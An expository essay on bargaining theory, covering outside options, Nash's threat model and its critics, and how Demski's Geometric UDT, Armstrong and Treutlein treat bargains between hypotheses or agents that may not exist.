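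In the model where delay reduces the value of an agreement, it is a mistake to give party 2 a larger share because she could get 3 units elsewhere. If she refuses an offer, she can leave for those 3 units or make a counter-offer, which is worth 4.74 to her when δ is 0.9. She would rather stay, so party 1 can ignore any threat to leave. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches (5, 5), just as it would if she had nowhere else to go. If she could get 6 elsewhere, she would leave unless party 1 offered her that much, and the split would be (4, 6).

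Economists call the two methods "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out", and *Honesty and Informal Agreements* also uses these names. The table shows the results when delay causes almost no loss.

| What party 2 could get elsewhere | Treated as her disagreement payoff | Treated as an option to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| 3 | (3.5, 6.5) | (5, 5) |
| 5 | (2.5, 7.5) | (5, 5) |
| 6 | (2, 8) | (4, 6) |
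| 8 | (1, 9) | (2, 8) |

*On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* criticizes legal scholars for often assuming an equal split of the joint gains, even when the parties have alternatives that benefit them only if someone ends the talks.

The 3 units do belong in the disagreement point if party 2 might receive them without choosing to leave. Suppose neither party minds delay, but after each refusal there is a small chance that an outside event ends the talks. If party 2 then gets 3 instead of nothing, she can hold out for a larger share. As the chance of such an event approaches zero, the split approaches (3.5, 6.5).

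Binmore and colleagues also give a formula for talks under both pressures. If chance ends the talks at rate λ, the parties discount the future at rate ρ, and a party gets b when the talks break down, its disagreement payoff is λb/(λ + ρ). If λ and ρ are equal, half of party 2's 3 units counts, so the disagreement point is (0, 1.5) and the split is (4.25, 5.75). For a strike, they set the disagreement point at what each side receives while the strike lasts. A worker's savings or temporary earnings during the strike therefore affect the wage, while a permanent job elsewhere affects it only if that job is better than the deal on offer.

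These results depend on when a party can leave. In the model above, party 2 can leave only after refusing an offer from party 1, so he always gets a last chance to keep her. Avner Shaked studied talks in which she can leave as soon as party 1 refuses her offer, for example by hanging up the telephone. She can then say that her offer is final, and he believes her in some equilibria but not in others.

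Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find a similar problem when the alternative is another buyer. A seller can sell to one of two buyers. If the good is worth 10 to the first and 3 to the second, treating the second buyer as an outside option predicts a sale to the first at a price of 5. This prediction holds if strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If strategies may also depend on earlier moves, very patient parties could settle on any price from 5 to 10.

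An option that nobody takes can hurt the person who has it. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, by Wickelgren, models a buyer who can show that she doesn't value a good highly by delaying her response. If the seller can end the talks and sell on the open market, she is less able to do this. Buyers who value the good highly then become less willing to accept the seller's offer at once, which leaves him worse off.

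### What people do with outside options

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two ways of treating outside options. The conventional method predicts that a better option always improves its holder's deal, while the strategic model predicts that the option makes no difference unless its holder would otherwise take it. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

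With 10 units to divide, the predictions are easiest to tell apart when the option is worth 5, because they then differ by 2.5 units. An option worth nothing or nearly 10 units can't distinguish them.

A broader experiment gave the theory less support. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the parties often wasted some of the gains. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference. The theory therefore seems better at predicting how a change in the options affects bargaining than at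 predicting the exact split.

People may also take an outside option because they fear a hard bargain. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) studies a game in which party 1 claims a share while party 2 either claims a share or leaves. If she leaves, she gets a fixed payment and he gets nothing. If she stays and their claims add up to more than the total, both get nothing. Suppose they have 10 units to divide and she can leave with 3. If she expects him to claim 8, she can safely claim only 2, so she does better to leave. He then gets nothing because of a claim she only expected him to make.

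### Choosing what happens if the talks fail

So far the disagreement point has been fixed. But if the parties can hurt each other when talks fail, each has a reason to threaten to do so. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover such threats.

In the model Binmore and colleagues describe, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

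The second stage on its own has too many equilibria. If party 1 expects party 2 to demand 8 of the 10 units, his best reply is to demand 2, and the same reasoning supports any other division. Nash therefore made the parties slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so each must weigh a larger share against the risk of asking for too much. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which they might agree converge on his 1950 solution, and the split then depends on the threats.

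Suppose that after failed talks each party can harm the other by 4 units at a cost to itself of 1. Nash's rule gives party 1

u₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

and party 2 the rest, so each party wants its own disagreement payoff to be high compared with the other's.

| Threats | Disagreement point | Split |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Only party 2 threatens | (−4, −1) | (3.5, 6.5) |
| Only party 1 threatens | (−1, −4) | (6.5, 3.5) |
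| Both threaten | (−5, −5) | (5, 5) |

Each party gains 1.5 units by making the threat, whatever the other does, so both make it. They end up with the same split as if neither had, but each would now lose 5 more units if talks broke down. If only party 2 can make the threat, she gets 6.5, the same as when we counted a 3-unit alternative as her disagreement payoff. In both cases her fallback is 3 units better than his, either because someone else would pay her or because carrying out the threat would hurt him more than her.

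The man who hates drumming could use this model to justify charging the tenant for his silence. A month of drumming would cost her $100 and him $10, so avoiding it saves them $110 in total, or $55 each if they split it equally. He saves only $10 by not drumming, so she would have to pay him the other $45.

Nash's threats have to be binding, because a party that could reconsider after the talks failed would not give up 1 unit just to hurt the other. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's single encounter.

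Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested what happens when threats are not binding. Pairs of players exchanged proposals in real time over how to divide 100 tokens, knowing what each would receive if they failed to agree. In some versions, one player could respond to disagreement by doing enormous damage to the other at a high cost to herself. Each pair played only once, so a selfish player would never have used this power, and a partner who expected her to be selfish would have ignored it.

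When one player could make a threat, the other earned considerably less than in the version without it, but the player with the threat did not earn significantly more overall. Some carried out the threat, which hurt both players. Pairs also reached more agreements, but mostly when disagreeing would have given them more in total. Players with the threat gained mainly when they faced an especially tough partner and visibly activated it. Nash's model predicts a gain for a player who can commit to the threat in advance, but these players could not.

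### Threats that depend on the other side giving in

One objection to Nash's theory of threats is that it rewards people for becoming dangerous. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor makes this objection to the CoCo value, a rule for dividing money that gives two parties the same result as Nash's threat model. Suppose someone invents a way to hurt you that costs her nothing and that you would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the CoCo value, she can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone then has a reason to invent nastier weapons that they never intend to use, to improve their position in negotiations.

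Diffractor blames one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, that having more actions can never leave a party worse off. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that he swerve some of the time. Likewise, you might pay a lot to someone who couldn't help harming you, but that doesn't mean you should pay the same to someone who could leave you alone.

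Diffractor is also suspicious of the disagreement point. Party 2 chooses to harm party 1 because she knows he will accept an even split of the gains from avoiding the harm. If talks began to fail, she would wish she had chosen something else.

The proposed remedy is to use a disagreement point where each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does, and then split any further gains equally. In the example above, neither party would give up 1 unit to harm the other, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the split is (5, 5), even if only party 2 has the power to do harm. The man who hates drumming gets nothing. The man who enjoys it would play anyway, which is worth $20 to him and costs the tenant $100. Stopping him saves $80 in total, so she pays him $60.

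Diffractor would let the parties coordinate their fallback actions, for example by tossing a coin, as long as neither would gain by departing from the result. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. These equilibria are easier to compute than ordinary Nash equilibria, and choosing between two of them at random gives another correlated equilibrium.

But there are often many of them. Suppose that if the talks fail, there is a market pitch worth 3 units that only one party can use, and each loses 1 unit if both try to take it. Party 1 could take it, party 2 could take it, or they could toss a coin for it. The final split would be (6.5, 3.5), (3.5, 6.5) or (5, 5) respectively, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what each group could achieve on its own, because that depends on whether everyone else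 is cooperating, fighting or forming groups too.

One commenter objects that the criticism is updateful, because it depends on what party 2 would want to do once the talks have failed. For an agent that follows UDT, the best policy may include carrying out a threat if having that policy produces a better bargain. The commenter also points out that Diffractor's remedy gives people a reason to change their preferences before they negotiate. The drummer did much the same when he joined a band that fines absent members, and under this remedy his drumming would count as the fallback.

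The first objection is right that an agent may commit itself to a threat, but the other party can commit itself too. Suppose only party 2 can make the threat, and party 1 might refuse to deal with her at all if she does. She gets 6.5 if he gives in, but loses 1 if he refuses and she carries it out. Without a threat she would get 5. If he gives in with probability q, the threat pays only if

6.5q − (1 − q) > 5

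so q has to be above 0.8. Party 1 therefore has a good reason to be known for refusing. But if he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses 4, whereas giving in would have left him with 3.5. Suppose everyone threatens him if he is known to give in, and a fraction r of people threaten him even if he is known to refuse. Refusing is worth 5(1 − r) − 4r = 5 − 9r, which is more than 3.5 only if r is below one in six.

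Nash's threat model leaves out this kind of refusal, because it assumes that once both parties have made their threats, they will split the gains from not carrying them out. Diffractor's remedy doesn't account for people who will make threats whatever the other party's policy is. The disagreement point an agent should use therefore depends on how its opponents respond to its policy, as the right choice did for the hitchhiker and the victim of blackmail.

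The commenter also suggests using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This would ensure that both parties prefer the agreement to the likely alternative. But when people reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened without one, so the commenter proposes assuming that some talks will fail and learning from those. That evidence could be misleading, because people who fail to agree may be more willing to carry out their threats than people who settle.

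## Can an agent bargain with versions of itself that did not come about?

An agent can choose its policy as though its possible selves had to agree on it, each judging by its own interests. Whether the agent then honours a trade it was never offered depends on what each possible self would get without a deal and on how the agent divides the possibilities into bargaining parties.

Demski proposed a method of this kind in *Geometric UDT*, partly to turn open-minded updatelessness into a formula. Demski wanted an agent that chooses whole policies, as UDT does, but can't completely sacrifice one possibility for a better average.

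### Hypotheses as bargaining parties

Demski's example is a choice between making puppies and making rainbows. Here, the choice is made by an AI system that will find out which of them people value. When the two hypotheses about values are nosy neighbours, each assigns value to what the system makes in both worlds. The averages in this table don't show how differently the policies treat the two hypotheses.

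| Policy | Value if rainbows are what matters | Value if puppies are what matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT therefore picks rainbows, which leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing.

Demski argues that a world need not exist for an agent to care about rainbows in it, odd as that may seem, as long as the actual world contains facts about what would have happened there. For example, somebody might simulate that world in detail. Similarly, people who care about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, may already care about them even when no computer is running the game.

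Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is what each would get from an updateful policy, and the agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains, as in the Nash solution. With two hypotheses, the product is

[EU(policy | H₁) − EU(updateful policy | H₁)] × [EU(policy | H₂) − EU(updateful policy | H₂)]

where EU(policy | H₁) is the policy's expected utility if hypothesis H₁ is true. The updateful system makes whatever turns out to matter, so the disagreement point is (100, 90).

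There are no gains from trade here. If the system makes rainbows more often, by a fraction x of one world's output, the rainbow hypothesis gains 100x and the puppy hypothesis loses 90x. The product of these changes is −9,000x², which is largest when x is zero. The system therefore has no reason to change the updateful policy, and the puppy hypothesis keeps its 90. The formula gives the same score to making whichever good turns out not to matter, so the system also needs a tie-breaking rule.

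The bargain always leads to a policy that is best on some prior, though not necessarily on the agent's own. Demski calls the first the fair prior and the agent's own the honest prior. In this example, the honest prior gives rainbows a probability of 1/2 and the fair prior gives them 9/19, or about 47%. At 9/19, all four policies have the same average, so always making rainbows no longer beats the other three.

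### A case with something to trade

Suppose instead that each world is better suited to making the good that doesn't matter there. In the world where rainbows matter, the system can make 100 rainbows or 300 puppies. In the world where puppies matter, it can make 100 puppies or 300 rainbows. Under the hypothesis that a good matters, each unit of it is worth 1, and it still counts in both worlds.

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Product of gains |
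|---|---|---|---|
| Make what matters | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Make the other good | 300 | 300 | 200 × 200 = 40,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 400 | 0 | 300 × (−100) = −30,000 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 400 | (−100) × 300 = −30,000 |

The system makes the good that turns out not to matter, because this policy triples the result under each hypothesis. If rainbows turn out to matter, it makes 300 puppies and no rainbows. This counts as a success under the rainbow hypothesis because the system would have made 300 rainbows in the world where puppies matter, but those rainbows will never exist. Someone who cares only about rainbows in the actual world has gained nothing from the bargain and lost 100 rainbows.

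With even odds, UDT also recommends this swap, which averages 300. But if the prior gives the rainbow hypothesis 80%, always making rainbows averages 0.8 × 400 = 320, so UDT again chooses a policy that yields nothing if the puppy hypothesis is true. Geometric UDT still swaps, because the product of gains doesn't include the prior probabilities.

Demski also suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the system still makes rainbows if puppies matter. If rainbows matter, it makes puppies about 87% of the time and rainbows the rest of the time. The rainbow hypothesis then gets about 313 and the puppy hypothesis 260.

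The weights make the result depend less on how finely someone divides the prior. Without them, splitting the rainbow hypothesis into four hypotheses that differ only in an irrelevant detail would count its gain four times in the product, favouring rainbows as much as an 80% weight does. With the weights, each of the four gets a quarter of the original exponent, so the split makes no difference.

### Omega's coin as a bargain

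Demski's post does not apply the method to counterfactual mugging, so the calculations here do not come from it. An updateful agent refuses to pay and gets nothing after either coin result, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The table shows what the agent gains by paying instead, in Nesov's version and in the symmetric one where Omega asks for money whichever way the coin falls.

| How the agent divides the prior | Nesov's version | Symmetric version |
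|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails are separate parties, and each counts only its own result | +$10,000 and −$100: refuses | +$9,900 and +$9,900: pays |
| One hypothesis covers both results | +$4,950: pays | +$9,900: pays |

The figures for the symmetric version apply to an updateful agent that follows causal decision theory. If the agent instead follows evidential decision theory and treats its answers to the two requests as evidence of each other, it already pays, so a bargain would gain it nothing.

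The rows still differ when the gains are weighted by probability. With the weights, splitting a hypothesis into parts with the same payoffs does no harm, but heads and tails have very different payoffs in Nesov's version. If a single hypothesis covers everything, the agent maximises its average gain, as in UDT. Each further division creates another party that can block a deal it would lose from.

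The party that blocks a deal can be very improbable. Suppose Omega makes the same deal on ten separate coins, and the agent treats each of the 1,024 sequences as a party. A policy of always paying gains $49,500 on average. Every party whose sequence has at least one head gains at least $9,100, but the party with ten tails loses $1,000 and so blocks the policy.

The agent cannot avoid this problem by waiting until it has won something, because to win its first reward it must be willing to pay after tails when it has no winnings. If that coin and all the later ones land tails, the agent has paid at least $100 and received nothing. Any policy that sometimes pays therefore leaves the agent worse off in some sequence, so the agent refuses all ten deals.

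Someone who thinks only the actual result matters will treat heads and tails as separate parties, while someone who still gives weight to both results will put them in one hypothesis. Using the method, each will then reach the answer they already thought right, so it can't settle whether to pay Omega.

Both results of a fair coin arguably belong inside one hypothesis, because a single description of the world, including the coin's odds, covers them both. The possible values of a digit of π look more like rival hypotheses, since only one of them is consistent with the rest of mathematics. An agent that divided its prior this way would pay when the deal depended on a coin and refuse when it depended on a digit. At least one of Demski's readers had the same inclination.

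The disagreement point can change the answer even if the parties stay the same. Demski's agent with $500 treated heads and tails separately and still paid Omega twice. It multiplied its total wealth after heads by its total wealth after tails, which amounts to a disagreement point of $0. After paying $100, it was still $400 above that point. If the disagreement point had been the $500 it already had, every payment would have been a loss after tails, and the agent would have refused from the start.

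### Hypotheses that block every gain

Demski acknowledges that the method works badly when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the case with gains from trade, one under which more statues are always better and one under which fewer are. The swap between puppies and rainbows doesn't affect the number of statues, so the four gains are 200, 200, 0 and 0. Their product is zero, the same as with no deal, so the rule no longer ranks the swap higher. If a policy did change the number of statues, the gain for one of the two new hypotheses would be negative.

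A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair therefore spoils the whole bargain, and Demski agreed that it seemed to. Treutlein (2023) uses a definition for other bargains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that avoids this problem. It leaves a party out of the product if that party cannot gain without pushing another below the disagreement point, but still rules out agreements that would make the excluded party worse off. Under this definition, the two statue hypotheses drop out of the product, the swap harms neither of them, and the agent makes the swap.

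This repair fails if the trade affects one of the excluded parties. In the extreme case, every hypothesis has an exact opposite, so no policy can help one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning to generate the hypotheses. He suggests that the bargain might then include only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen to very probably contain what people really value.

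A single hypothesis can also block a deal. Suppose the agent gives some probability to Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward updateful behaviour. The updateful policy already earns that reward, and paying Omega would forfeit it. The agent therefore refuses to pay, however improbable Lizard World is, whereas plain UDT would pay if Lizard World were improbable enough. Bargaining does ensure that strange worlds cannot make the agent do worse on Earth than an updateful agent would, but in this case the agent loses the benefit of being updateless.

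A different commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. This causes a problem even in the easy version of puppies and rainbows, where each hypothesis's payoff depends only on its own world. If the system makes whichever good doesn't matter, it achieves nothing in either world. Its gains relative to the disagreement point of (100, 90) are −100 and −90, and their product is 9,000. The updateful policy scores zero, so the formula as Demski wrote it selects the worst of the four policies. Treutlein's approach fixes this by excluding policies that leave any hypothesis below its disagreement payoff before multiplying.

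The same commenter worried that the weighted version would favour improbable hypotheses if their expected values were below 1. That isn't a problem, because measuring one hypothesis's gains in different units multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Was always making rainbows a mistake?

One of Demski's readers thought that plain UDT was right. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the reader argued, it makes no difference which world the agent is in, so it should make rainbows everywhere because they take fewer resources to make. On this view, the result looks wrong only because real people want to follow a good process for finding out what they value. A system built to follow that process would not average over the two hypotheses.

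Demski answered that even odds on puppies and rainbows can describe either the preferences themselves or uncertainty about which values are the true ones. Always making rainbows is correct if the odds describe the preferences. But if they describe uncertainty, people would want the system to serve their true values, and always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if they valued puppies.

The reader replied that the distinction disappears if the true values are nosy no matter which values they turn out to be. Demski granted that the expected-utility argument for letting the system learn depends on values not being nosy. He instead defended Geometric UDT as a guarantee, claiming that people know it is better by their true values before they know what those values are.

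Geometric UDT leaves no hypothesis worse off than an updateful system would, since each gets at least its disagreement payoff. But it can do worse than always making rainbows, which is worth 200 to people if they value rainbows in both worlds, while Geometric UDT is worth only 100 to them. Choosing the bargain means giving up some average value so that no hypothesis gets nothing. That goal is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from maximising expected utility on the honest prior.

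Another commenter suggested changing the system's goal so that it tries to match its output to the values it observes in its own world and ignores what it would have done elsewhere. Each hypothesis would then count only its own world, and UDT would make whatever mattered there. In his post, Demski had already considered giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but he was reluctant because human values may really be nosy, and the commenter's fix carries the same risk.

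### Agents that may not exist

Armstrong considered a similar bargain between two agents with different values, either of which might not exist. They can never meet, but each can spend resources on what the other values. He describes several ways to decide how much each should spend:

- **Waiting souls.** The agents settle the terms before the universe begins. They weight each agent's utility by the probability that it will exist, so that a very improbable agent doesn't count as much as a certain one.
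- **Existing souls.** An agent's utility counts only in worlds where that agent exists. If the two cannot both exist, neither does anything for the other.
- **Advantage only.** An agent takes part only if it expects to gain, given that it exists. The disagreement point is no trade.

To compare the two schemes, suppose each agent exists with probability q, independently of the other. An agent can add x to the other's utility by giving up x²/2 of its own, so each extra unit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. Under the waiting souls scheme, both utilities have the same weight, so each agent that exists gives 1 and loses 0.5. Under the existing souls scheme, each agent that exists allows for the chance that the other doesn't, so it gives only q and loses q²/2.

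| Probability that each agent exists | Waiting souls, judged before anyone exists | Waiting souls, judged by an agent that exists | Existing souls, judged by an agent that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.02 |

Under the waiting souls scheme, an agent with a one in five chance of existing expects to gain 0.1 from the agreement beforehand but to lose 0.3 once it exists. The same conflict arises with Omega's coin, with tails in place of existence. Armstrong rejected this kind of deal as insurance that arrives too late. The existing souls scheme avoids the loss, but halving q cuts the gains to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because the other agent is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does.

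The existing souls scheme can still harm an agent whose trading partner is much more likely to exist than it is. Suppose A certainly exists and B exists with probability 0.2. B knows that A exists, so it gives A a benefit of 1 and loses 0.5 by doing so. A gives only 0.2, because B probably doesn't exist. B ends up 0.3 worse off than without the trade, so it would decline if it only accepts trades that benefit it. If B gave 0.5 instead, it would gain 0.075 and A would expect to gain 0.08, so both could accept this smaller trade.

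The agent in Nesov's problem is like an existing soul whose partner cannot exist, since the coin can't land both ways. If it cares only about its own result, it should keep its $100 under both the existing souls scheme and the advantage only scheme. Armstrong adds that agents with different ideas of fairness may not reach a deal, and that any such difficulty leaves fewer agents to trade with.

### Gains that shrink with belief

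Treutlein's model concerns agents that do exist, in separate parts of a very large universe, where they cannot affect each other. An agent in one part may decide to help agents elsewhere that have different values, because its decision is evidence that similar agents are deciding the same way. No one makes or accepts an offer, but Treutlein argues that these agents still need to settle on a compromise. He thinks they could plausibly converge on the Nash solution without communicating.

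He groups agents into types according to their values and circumstances. What an agent of type t can expect from everyone else is

(number of other agents) × Σ P(another agent is of type t′ | own type is t) × (help from type t′)

where the sum is over all types t′. If there are very many agents, an agent's effect on its own part of the universe hardly matters by comparison. Its gains from trade depend on how likely it thinks other types are. An agent that is certain everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with.

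Treutlein works out examples with two types of agent that have equal starting resources and are equally likely beforehand. Once an agent knows its own type, it may think that others probably share it. The disagreement point is what each type gets if everyone pursues only their own values. Utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it in one example and with their logarithm in another. In the logarithmic case, the first few units of resources matter far more than later ones. The table uses his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

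| Probability of the other type | Gain over no trade, square root | Gain over no trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The square root column reproduces Armstrong's double decrease. In the logarithmic case, an agent can give away a large part of its resources and lose little by its own values, so it gains from trade even if the other type is fairly unlikely.

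Like Demski, Treutlein insists on measuring gains from a disagreement point, because maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities can leave someone worse off than having no compromise. This can happen even when the utilities are rescaled to have the same spread. In one of his examples, the compromise with the highest rescaled total gives one player 3 more than he would get without a compromise and the other player 1 less. Treutlein thinks the losing player would refuse, and that an updateless player would also refuse if it expected a loss under its prior. Nesov's agent expects a gain under its prior, so requiring that no player lose from the compromise rules out paying Omega only if the agent after tails counts as a separate player.

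Treutlein is less sure which disagreement point to use, since his agents never negotiate and so there are no talks that could fail. One candidate comes from Nash's threat model. In one example, threats lead to an agreement that gives the players 2.5 and 4.75, although each would have got 3 if both had pursued their own interests. Treutlein doubts that agents who make no explicit threats should bargain from such a point, and thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Demski's updateful baseline also leaves out threats, because in each world the agent does what is best given the evidence there and does not try to harm other hypotheses.

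With more than two parties, some may do better with a separate deal. Treutlein gives a case in which no agreement can prevent this while leaving everyone at least as well off as at the disagreement point where all pursue their own values. When two players cooperate, they may harm a third, who then gets less than if nobody had cooperated. The two would do worse if they included the third on terms that made up for the harm. Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using that disagreement point. As Demski suggests, a winning coalition of hypotheses could similarly make a deal at the expense of those outside it. The excluded hypotheses would lose the minimum that the updateful policy was meant to guarantee, and one of them might turn out to be true.
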